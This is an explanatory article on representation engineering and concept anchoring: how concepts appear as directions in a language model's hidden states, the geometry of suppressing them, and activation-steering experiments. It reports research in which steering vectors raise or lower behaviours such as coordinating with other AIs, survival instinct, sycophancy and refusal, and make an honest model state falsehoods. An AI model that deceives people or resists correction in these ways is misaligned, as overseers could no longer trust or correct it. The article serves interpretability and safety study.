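# Concept anchoring and representation engineering: controlling what a language model represents

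## What a concept representation is and how it can be changed

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers vary with what the text is about, such as a colour, a mood, or whether somebody is lying. Representation engineering means finding such patterns in a trained model and using them to monitor or change its behaviour. In concept anchoring, a developer instead decides before training where among the numbers a chosen concept should be represented, and then trains the model to represent it there.

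In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave that name to a line of research they saw emerging, and divided it into "reading" (locating a concept inside the model) and "control" (using what has been located). Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, introduced "concept-anchored representation engineering" in 2025 in posts on the forum LessWrong, and sought funding for it in *Concept-anchored representation engineering for alignment* (2025). By December of that year the method had a shorter name, which Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) used in the first full account of it, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*.

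### One sentence through a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose one of them receives the unfinished sentence "The ripe tomato is". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, perhaps four in this case. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The model therefore starts with one list for each position in the sentence, and the list for "tomato" is the same whether the word before it is "ripe" or "rotten".

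The layers change that. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the list at "is" can come to carry something about tomatoes and ripeness. Information never flows backwards, from a later token to an earlier one. The second part, a small network that goes by the name of multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list that was already there:

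new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers at one position after one layer. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and the running total at a position, from the embedding to the last layer, is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to this addition. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

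After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position, the one above "is", by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The final position matters most because it is the only one with access to the whole input. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and "red" presumably gets a high one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the input, and repeats the process for the next token.

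Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next, while the model computes its activations afresh for each text. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the state at layer 20 is the embedding plus the outputs of the first 20 layers, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. If someone adds a vector to the state at layer 10, it becomes part of this sum, and later layers respond to it as they would to the outputs of earlier layers.

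### Concepts as directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified across contexts. "Red" and "financial institution" are concepts, but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the side of a river. "Deception" would also qualify if the model's states had something in common across a forged invoice, a bluff at cards and a false alibi. Some concepts may have no human name.

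The claim that a model represents a concept has two parts. The first is that some property of the hidden states varies with the presence of the concept, so that one could tell from the hidden states alone whether the text concerns it. The second is that changing this property causes the model's behaviour to change in the corresponding way. Barez and colleagues require both before they call something a "feature", their word for whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept.

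A concept sometimes has its own neuron, a single number that rises when the concept is present. More often, one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, and switching it off would disturb them all. Researchers therefore study directions instead of single neurons. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept direction is an arrow in that space along which states vary with the presence of the concept.

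Suppose a hidden state has only two dimensions, h = (2, 1), and the direction for "red" is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which measures how much "red" the state contains. The concept is represented by both numbers in the state together, not by either one alone. Adding 3v to the state raises the measure from 2 to 5, and subtracting 2v from the original state lowers it to zero.

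The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions that can be added and scaled. Its best-known illustration dates from 2013, before the transformer, when Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman" in a neural network's word vectors, as if a single direction separated male from female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term in its present sense in 2022. It counts 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025.

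The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions. It has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is that only some features are linear. Lee and colleagues reasonably object that the weak form is hard to refute and that success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with the next. But editing a single concept only requires that concept to be close enough to linear in the model being edited.

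### Finding a direction, and what gets in the way

To find a direction, researchers usually start with two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. They run both through the model, record the hidden states at some layer, and either subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's or train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell from a hidden state whether the concept is present. A linear probe is a list of weights to multiply with the state, as in the toy case above, plus a constant.

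A successful probe establishes only the first of the two claims, that the information is present. Later layers may not use it, and finding out whether they do requires an intervention. The direction also depends on the texts used to find it. If all the deceptive examples are longer than the honest ones, the direction may partly measure length. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish this problem from one that better data would not fix, which is that the model itself may encode the same concept differently in different contexts, such as direct requests and requests wrapped in role-play. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. Strictly, a direction labelled "deception" is one that separated particular texts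 at a particular layer of a particular model.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that writes about many subjects presumably needs far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This works because any one text involves few of these features, but it also causes interference, in which a strong signal along one direction shows up faintly in measurements of others.

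Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far such packing can go. If at most k features are active at once, and linear probes must recover each of m features to within a small error, then a number of dimensions proportional to k² × log m is enough. Squaring the total number of features doubles this figure, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. The paper also distinguishes the direction a feature adds to the state from the direction that best measures it, which people often treat as the same. In its example, the contributions of "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe can still read "cat" perfectly if the probe's direction is at right angles to the contribution of "happy". The best direction for detecting a concept therefore may not be the right one to add or remove.

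Models can pack features in this way, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons with several meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the mixture without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on hidden states recorded from the finished model. Its first half turns a state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the state by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. If the rebuilding succeeds with few active entries, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and a person or another model can name it after looking at the texts that activate it. The training needs no labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular concept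 will get its own entry. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model.

### Four ways to change behaviour

Suppose a developer wants a model to deceive people less. The oldest methods do not require knowing what happens inside the model. Prompting adds an instruction ("answer honestly") or a few examples of good answers to the input. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on examples of the wanted outputs or with a reward for them, until its weights have changed enough to produce the wanted behaviour.

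In activation steering, the developer finds a direction for deception as above, then uses it to change the hidden state at one or more layers while the model runs. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) gives the common form as h ← h + αv, where h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to reduce the concept. A variant, suppression, removes only the part of the state that lies along v. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a landscape with a ball rolling through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the ball's starting point, and steering deflects the ball as it rolls.

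Some papers, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), use "representation engineering" and "activation engineering" interchangeably for this family of methods. Zou and colleagues used "representation engineering" more broadly, to cover reading a concept as well as controlling it, and also methods that tune the model's weights towards a wanted representation. Steering is the most common form of representation engineering.

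Anchoring begins earlier than any of these, during training. The developer labels a small share of the examples that involve the concept and adds a penalty that grows as the hidden states of those labelled examples point further away from a direction chosen beforehand, such as the model's first dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski used the colour red as their test concept. Anchoring prepares the model for a later edit and is not supposed to change its behaviour by itself. The edit can be suppression along the direction the developer already knows, or weight ablation, which sets to zero the weights that write to and read from that direction.

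| | When it acts | What it changes | Labels or examples | Reversible? | Location of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | While the model runs | The input text | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Yes: delete the text | Not needed |
| Fine-tuning | After the main training | The weights | Many examples of wanted outputs, or a reward | Hard to reverse, unless the changes sit in a detachable add-on | Not needed |
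| Activation steering | While the model runs | The hidden states | Contrasting examples, usually fewer than for fine-tuning | Yes: stop adding the direction | Unknown at first; requires a search |
| Concept anchoring | During training, with an edit afterwards | The training penalty, and through it the weights | Labels for under 0.1% of training examples per concept, in the toy networks of Fraser and Wielopolski | Suppression yes, weight ablation no | Fixed in advance |

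The case for anchoring depends on the last column. A model may hold several partial copies of a concept, and a search after training can find one and miss the others. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser (2026) asks how someone who had found features for the Golden Gate Bridge would know they had found them all. If training gathers the concept in a place reserved for it, the search might be unnecessary.

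The premise is sound enough, and Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They note that a direction that steers refusal need not be its only representation. Anchoring may not solve this problem, because attracting labelled examples to one place does not by itself stop a model from keeping a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Fraser also leaves open whether a transformer could bypass an edit by using attention to fetch the concept again from the tokens where it appeared. Anchoring also requires someone to choose the concept before training starts, so it can't address a fault that developers first notice in a finished model unless further training can still move the concept to a new place. Fraser plans to test whether it can.

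## Theory: what geometry predicts about editing a concept

If a developer knows the direction along which a model represents a concept, they can use basic trigonometry to calculate how much of the concept an edit will remove and how much it will damage other concepts, before running the edited model. This is a large part of anchoring's appeal. *SCA2*, Fraser's project page for the work on transformers, promises side effects that a developer can "bound analytically from the geometry". The calculation is exact for the hidden state at one layer, but the model's behaviour also depends on what later layers do with that state.

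### What suppression removes

Take a hidden state z and a concept direction v, and scale both to length one. The amount of the concept in the state, measured as in the two-number example for "red", is their dot product, z·v, which for vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Call it c. The part of the state that lies along v is then c times v, and suppression subtracts it:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

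Nothing along v remains, since z′·v = c − c = 0. The squared length of the remainder is

|z′|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

so the state loses c² of its squared length. Squared lengths are convenient here because, by Pythagoras, the squared parts of a state along directions at right angles add up to the whole, and one can think of them as shares.

Suppose v is the direction for red. A state with c = 1 contains only red, and suppression reduces it to zero. A state with c = 0.5 (perhaps orange) is at 60 degrees to red and loses 25% of its squared length. A state with c = 0 is unchanged.

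The same formula gives the side effects on another concept with direction u. The edit changes a probe's reading of that concept from z·u to z·u − (z·v)(u·v). The difference is the amount of red in the state multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two concepts, so the reading stays the same if the state contains no red or the concepts are at right angles. For a state lying wholly along u, the reading drops by a fraction (u·v)², which is 25% for concepts 60 degrees apart and 3% for concepts 80 degrees apart.

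The plain formula also takes 25% from a state with c = −0.5, so it would damage a concept that the model represents as the opposite of red. Fraser and Wielopolski describe a version that acts only on states with a positive cosine and, optionally, only on those above a threshold. A threshold a little above 0.5 would spare the orange state.

Predicting how suppression changes outputs, not just hidden states, takes further assumptions. Fraser and Wielopolski's networks are autoencoders. An encoder turns a colour into four or five numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from them. Suppression moves the state by a distance equal to the size of c. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the output moves in proportion, and the squared error in the rebuilt colour grows with c². The prediction also assumes that colours that resemble red point more nearly along v, which Fraser and Wielopolski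 describe as an empirical result of training rather than a mathematical identity.

The assumption about the decoder is least reliable when suppression is strong. At c = 1 the edit removes the entire state, which is not a small step, and for that case Fraser and Wielopolski use a separate argument that predicts an error of 1/4 for pure red. Weight ablation behaves differently because their network rescales the state to length one after the edit. The squared distance between the old and new states is then 2(1 − √(1 − c²)), which is close to c² when c is small but rises towards 2 as c approaches 1. They observed that the error grew with the cube of a colour's similarity to red, and suspected that the rescaling was the cause. The formula partly supports this explanation, since it grows faster than a square, although it doesn't yield a cube.

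### The cost of a misplaced direction

All of this assumes that v is the direction the model uses. Searching a finished model gives an estimate that is off by some angle φ. If a state lies wholly along the true direction and the developer removes the estimated direction instead, sin²φ of the state's squared length remains, which is 3% for an error of 10 degrees, 25% for 30 degrees and half for 45 degrees.

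The same error can also damage other concepts. Suppose the estimated direction for deception leans 30 degrees towards fiction, and the true directions for the two concepts are at right angles. Removing the estimated direction leaves a quarter of deception in place and also removes a quarter of fiction.

More data would shrink such an error if the concept had a single direction. But if its directions in direct requests and in role-play are 30 degrees apart, removing either one perfectly leaves a quarter of the other. Karlekar and colleagues propose CARE, which learns one direction common to all contexts plus a correction for each context at right angles to it. They tested it on grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity in four language models. The common direction carried over to contexts absent from its training data, and the corrections could make interventions more effective when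 the context was known. Developers who use CARE still have to list the contexts in advance.

### The completeness problem

A second copy of the concept is a more serious problem than a tilted estimate of the concept's direction. If the copy is orthogonal to the direction the developer removes, its cosine with that direction is zero, so the removal leaves it intact. This problem underlies Fraser's question about the Golden Gate Bridge features, and *SCA2* presents it as a completeness problem that no method applied after training can rule out.

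Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. In 2024 the LessWrong user jacob g w reported finding several different steering vectors in one language model that set off very similar behaviour. This is only suggestive, because the vectors were added to the model. They may all feed the same later mechanism, and the model might never produce most of them on its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, because they switched off neurons instead. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, so many neurons usually have to be changed before it gets the fact wrong.

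A single name can also cover two concepts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four models while they answered questionnaires about their appetite for risk and performed risky tasks. The directions that changed their answers were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. A developer who found a "risk-taking" direction through questionnaires and suppressed it might end up with a model that describes itself as cautious but still takes risks as before.

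Anchoring offers a partial answer because the state has a fixed length. When every state has length one, its squared components add up to one, so a labelled example with a cosine of 0.95 to its anchor has less than 10% of its squared length left for a copy elsewhere. This is a real constraint in an autoencoder whose state represents only a colour, but it is much looser in a language model, where the state for "tomato" must also represent grammar, position and whatever else the next word depends on. With a cosine of 0.3, 91% of the squared length lies outside the anchor direction. Even a small share might be enough for a usable copy, since a later layer can amplify a weak signal.

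### Room for a few anchors

In high dimensions, reserving directions for chosen concepts leaves most of the space available for everything else, because a random vector overlaps little with any fixed direction. The squared cosine between a direction v and a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d. To see why, we can rotate the axes so that v is one of them, which makes the squared cosine the square of one of the random vector's coordinates. The squares of all d coordinates add up to one, and each has the same average, so that average is 1/d.

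In a small experimental transformer with 64 dimensions, removing one direction takes away an average of 1/64, or 1.6%, of a random state's squared length, and the typical angle between the state and that direction is about 83 degrees. With 4,096 dimensions, the average loss is 0.024% and the typical angle is about 89 degrees. Removing one direction therefore barely affects an unrelated concept. Removing ten anchors at right angles to one another takes away ten times as much, 16% in the small model and 0.24% in the large one. In an autoencoder with four dimensions, a random state would lose 25% to a single removal, so training has to keep the other colours away from red.

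Nearly perpendicular directions still overlap slightly, and the overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at equal strength in random directions, their combined squared reading along v averages 100/d of the squared strength of one feature, or 2.4% at 4,096 dimensions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to have this sort of noise in exchange for storing extra features, but thinks it would be too much for the neurons of the MLP layers.

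Unlike random vectors, learned concepts often point in related directions when they are related in meaning, and a developer would most want to protect these neighbours. A small cosine between two concepts offers little reassurance, because almost any two vectors in 4,096 dimensions have one. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, criticizes two well-known papers on how models arrange concepts for a similar reason, arguing that the right angles they found between concepts occur practically everywhere, including places where they shouldn't.

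### One vector, four tasks

The formulas treat a concept as a quantity along a line, so a longer component means more of the concept, and two components together mean both concepts. In November 2026, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, published two experiments that challenge this view in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He targets two claims from a 2024 statement by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" says that the size of a component reflects how strongly a feature is present, or how confident the model is in it. "Composition as addition" says that a model represents several features together by adding their vectors.

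In his first experiment, Hewitt learned a single steering vector and four strengths at which to add it. At each strength, the vector steers the model towards a different task, and only that task. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative tone, as judged by a language model. Under intensity as scaling, a higher strength should have produced more of the same behaviour.

He then learned two vectors, each of which steered well for its own task. Their sum steered the model towards a third task unrelated to either.

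The obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, adjusting their entries until the wanted responses became likely, with a penalty for disturbing the model's output probabilities too much. A critic can say that vectors which correspond to real features, such as the difference between two average states or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, would behave better. Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. An average of states in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and vectors learned by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites critics to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, which he allows may be possible. He also grants that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule.

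His experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. He used an optimiser with thousands of adjustable numbers to search for a line with these unusual properties. Its success may not be very surprising. If many different vectors trigger the same behaviour, as the LessWrong finding from 2024 suggests, then the vectors that work for a given task may fill a sizeable region, and one line can pass through four such regions at different distances. The model could have ordinary concept directions as well, but this would still mean that later layers can respond to the length of a push in ways that no dot product predicts.

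Suppression is somewhat less exposed to this than steering, because it subtracts only the state's component along v, so nobody has to choose a strength. Anchoring also suggests a definition of naturalness of the kind Hewitt asks for, in which a direction is natural if training placed the concept's examples along it, so that ordinary inputs produce states there. Whether vectors like Hewitt's can meet this definition is still unknown. Even if the direction is natural, the edited state may be unnatural, as Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge. Their decoder was trained only on states of length one, and suppression makes states shorter.

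### Concepts that need more than one direction

Days of the week are a milder counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the part of the hidden states that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small language models, some groups showed the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and others showed the months the same way. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together, and by their tests the circle of days comes closer to being irreducible than typical groups do. The models also use the circle, since moving a hidden state along it changed the answers to questions of the form "two days after Monday" as predicted.

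Removing a single direction does not cleanly erase a concept that lies on a circle. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around an ideal circle, removing the direction that points at Monday reduces Monday's vector to zero. It also removes 39% of Tuesday's squared length, 5% of Wednesday's, and 81% of Thursday's, since Thursday is nearly opposite Monday. The seven days still land at different points on the remaining line, so a later layer could tell them apart.

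The reply is to reserve a subspace, spanned by several directions at right angles, and remove all of it. The share of squared length a state loses is then the sum of its squared cosines with those directions. Removing a plane from an unrelated state in 4,096 dimensions takes away 2/4,096 of its squared length on average. Fraser and Wielopolski include a penalty that pulls labelled examples into chosen dimensions without fixing their positions within them. They tried it on the colour wheel, which is also a circle. I think this reply works for cyclic concepts, which are "linear" in the sense that their circles lie within a plane.

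Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered three models around the weekday circle in equal steps. When they steered at an early layer, behaviour barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Steering close to the output gave a smoother response. Part of the pattern, but not all of it, comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves. Whether the days form spokes or a ring hardly matters for removing the concept, since both lie in a plane, but with spokes, moves of equal size within the plane can have very unequal effects.

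One of their results also supports the view that Hewitt argues against. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden states stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the uncertainty grew. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre. Intensity as scaling predicts roughly this pattern, and the result comes from ordinary sentences, without an optimised vector.

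Some features don't have a subspace of their own. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks marked each position in the sequence by the order of magnitude of the activations rather than by a direction. Features stored this way share the same directions, so removing the directions of one removes the others as well. The networks were small and the task was artificial, so the finding may not carry over to language models, but it shows that training doesn't always give each concept its own subspace.

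### What later layers do with the edit

Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why the transformer's design does not guarantee that additive edits work well. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20. But the vector also changes what the layers in between add, because they compute their outputs from the altered state. They rescale that state, pass it through nonlinear MLPs, and use attention to mix in information from other positions. Residual connections may make it easier for a model to learn functions in which additive edits work well, but experiments are needed to show whether it has learned them.

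Some of the predictions hold whatever the later layers do, because they are facts about vectors. These are the share of squared length removed, the change in a linear probe's reading at the edited layer, the sin²φ left by a misplaced direction, and the survival of a copy at right angles. The effect on later layers is also predictable when a state has no component along v. Suppression leaves that state unchanged, so a later layer computes the same output as it would without the edit, however non-linear it is. In a transformer, this requires that the states at all positions the layer draws on have no component along v.

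Most states in a language model will have a small component along v rather than none, which weakens the guarantee. A small edit has a small effect only if later layers don't amplify it, and Gupta and colleagues found that sensitivity varies even within one well-studied plane. A full bound on side effects would therefore need a limit on that amplification as well as an angle. Three claims hold only if the later layers respond roughly linearly: errors grow with c², half the edit has half the effect, and two edits together do what each does separately.

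Removing one concept can disrupt reasoning that uses another, even when their directions are orthogonal. Suppose a layer responds only when "red" and "traffic light" are both present. Removing red leaves the traffic-light component unchanged, as a probe would confirm, but the layer no longer responds and the model may no longer conclude that the car should stop.

Anchoring doesn't settle any of this, because its penalty applies to the position of the labelled states and not to the weights that read them. The later layers learn to use the anchored direction in whatever way helps them predict the next token. They could respond only above a threshold, or combine the direction with others. They might also recover a concept that no linear probe can detect. Garg and colleagues note that non-linear decoding can retrieve features from fewer dimensions than linear decoding requires. The number it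 needs is proportional to k × log(m/k), for k active features out of m.

Real models show one encouraging sign of being more orderly than they have to be. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If that also holds for concepts, a direction fixed at one layer would keep much the same meaning in later layers, but this wouldn't by itself show that those layers respond to it linearly.

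## Experiments that find a concept in a finished model and steer it

Most of the evidence for representation engineering comes from activation steering experiments, which often change the model's behaviour as intended. Since 2024, however, closer tests have shown that a vector that works on average can shift many individual answers away from the intended behaviour, and that the direction that best detects a concept often controls it poorly.

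### The recipe

To make a model answer more honestly, a developer can start by writing pairs of prompts that differ in honesty and as little else as possible, such as the same question followed by a true answer in one prompt and a false answer in the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses especially close pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and the same two options, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. The prompts differ only in the answer letter at the end.

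The developer then runs every prompt through the model and records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, usually the last. Subtracting the state for the dishonest prompt from the state for the honest one cancels much of what the two prompts share, and averaging over all pairs reduces the noise from individual questions:

v = average of (honest state − dishonest state)

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the developer uses two questions, one on geography and one on medicine. The honest and dishonest answers give the states (2, 1) and (−1, 0) for the geography question, and (6, 1) and (3, 0) for the medical question. Subtracting the dishonest state from the honest one gives (3, 1) both times, so v = (3, 1). To steer with a strength of 0.5, the developer adds half of v, and a state of (1, 0) becomes (2.5, 0.5).

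Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis instead, which finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out. They take the differences between paired states, flip the sign of every other difference, and apply the analysis to the results. In the example, the resulting points are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the line through them runs in the same direction as v. The developer still has to work out which of the line's two directions is honest.

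A probe can give a very different direction from the difference of means. In the example, the first number is higher for medicine than for geography whether or not the answer is honest, so it is lower for the honest geography answer (2) than for the dishonest medical one (3). The second number is 1 for both honest answers and 0 for both dishonest ones. A probe that separates the two groups by the widest possible margin therefore uses the direction (0, 1), which ignores the first number and sorts all four states correctly. The difference of means is a worse detector because it gives the honest geography answer a lower reading (7) than the dishonest medical one (9). But if later layers respond mainly to the first number, adding (3, 1) will change the model's answers, while adding (0, 1) will hardly affect them.

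The developer still has to choose a layer, usually by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues did this with two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The vectors had their largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the states for refusing and complying formed visibly separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

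Strength is harder to choose, because too weak a push does nothing and too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Blas and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed the best setting because they tried only a few values, such as 0.4 to 1.5, and the same value means a different strength at each layer. They made each vector half as long as the distance between the two groups' average states, then raised the strength until the text stopped being fluent. They tested 14 models on the five standard personality traits, which include extraversion. With the best type of vector, a trait's expression rose almost linearly with strength. "Intensity as scaling" predicts this, although Hewitt's specially built vectors do not behave this way. Pushing one trait also changed others, but not in the pattern psychologists expect in people.

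### The methods of 2023

Researchers steered image generators years before they steered language models. By 2016 they could make a generated face smile by moving the network's internal state along a "smile" direction. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a language model with vectors, but had to run an optimisation to find each one. The methods of 2023 needed much less computation because they calculated the vector directly from contrasting examples.

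Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention to make models more truthful. The method changes the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each collect different information from earlier positions. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, on the assumption that a good place to read a concept is also a good place to change it. While the model ran, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. Panickssery and colleagues say the method makes models more truthful on questions chosen to elicit false answers, with little loss of fluency.

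Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They made a wedding vector by subtracting the model's internal states for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings", then added it to the states near the start of an unrelated prompt. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, over 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector hardly affected the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

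Their results for less conspicuous targets were more modest. A vector against toxicity lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, another model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. When Llama 3 had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, steering raised its success rate from 42% to 67%, but the measure of disfluency more than doubled. The sample texts in the paper are each the best of three attempts, which makes the method look somewhat more dependable than it is.

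Zou and colleagues tried more abstract concepts, including honesty, morality and power. They derived an honesty direction from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and it distinguished the two in over 90% of held-out examples. Adding the direction made a model that had been lying answer truthfully, and subtracting it made an honest model deny that the world's highest mountain is in the Himalayas.

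The paper's numerical test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Without steering, the two smaller Llama 2 chat models chose the true answer 31.0% and 35.9% of the time. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised this to 34.1% and 42.4%. The largest gains, to 47.9% and 54.0%, came from a procedure that uses a different direction for each question instead of a single honesty direction. It runs the question under both a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adds the difference, which takes more than three times the computation.

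Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of the single pair used in activation addition, and called their method contrastive activation addition. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. The table gives the average probability that the larger Llama 2 model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

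| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering shifted six of the seven behaviours in both directions as intended. The exception was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which fell slightly when the researchers added its vector, although a drop of 0.03 over 50 questions means little. The sycophancy vector seemed to work better in free text. When a user suggested eating dessert at every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea with the vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Scores on a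 broad test of knowledge changed little under steering.

### Effects that differ between inputs

These averages don't show how steering affects individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) repeated contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how far the wanted answer's score exceeded the other answer's (its lead) at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these leads and called its slope the question's "steerability". If the lead rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the wanted answer.

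Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and some questions in each had a negative slope. In several datasets, almost half did. Noise alone would make about half the slopes negative if the vector had no effect. But in the datasets that responded worst to steering, the slopes often formed two separate clusters, which suggests that the vector had a consistent effect other than the intended one.

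The answer format was part of the cause. A vector often worked much better when the wanted answer was "A" than when it was "B", or better for "Yes" than for "No", and the better-performing answer varied between datasets. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data they used to compute the vectors, so balancing does not solve the problem. The format explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained.

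They also tested prompts with added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Steering was weaker on average, but it mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. The failures therefore seem to depend more on the concept, or on the dataset that represents it, than on the model.

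Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises this by saying that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not show. Tan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and two models that are now old, so the exact failure rates may not apply to free text or to current models.

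### Detecting a concept without controlling it

Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly. They compared several ways of finding a direction for "utility", or how pleasant a described situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Logistic regression, a standard type of probe, gave the most accurate detector, but adding or subtracting its direction had little or no effect on the model's text. The difference of means gave the best results overall.

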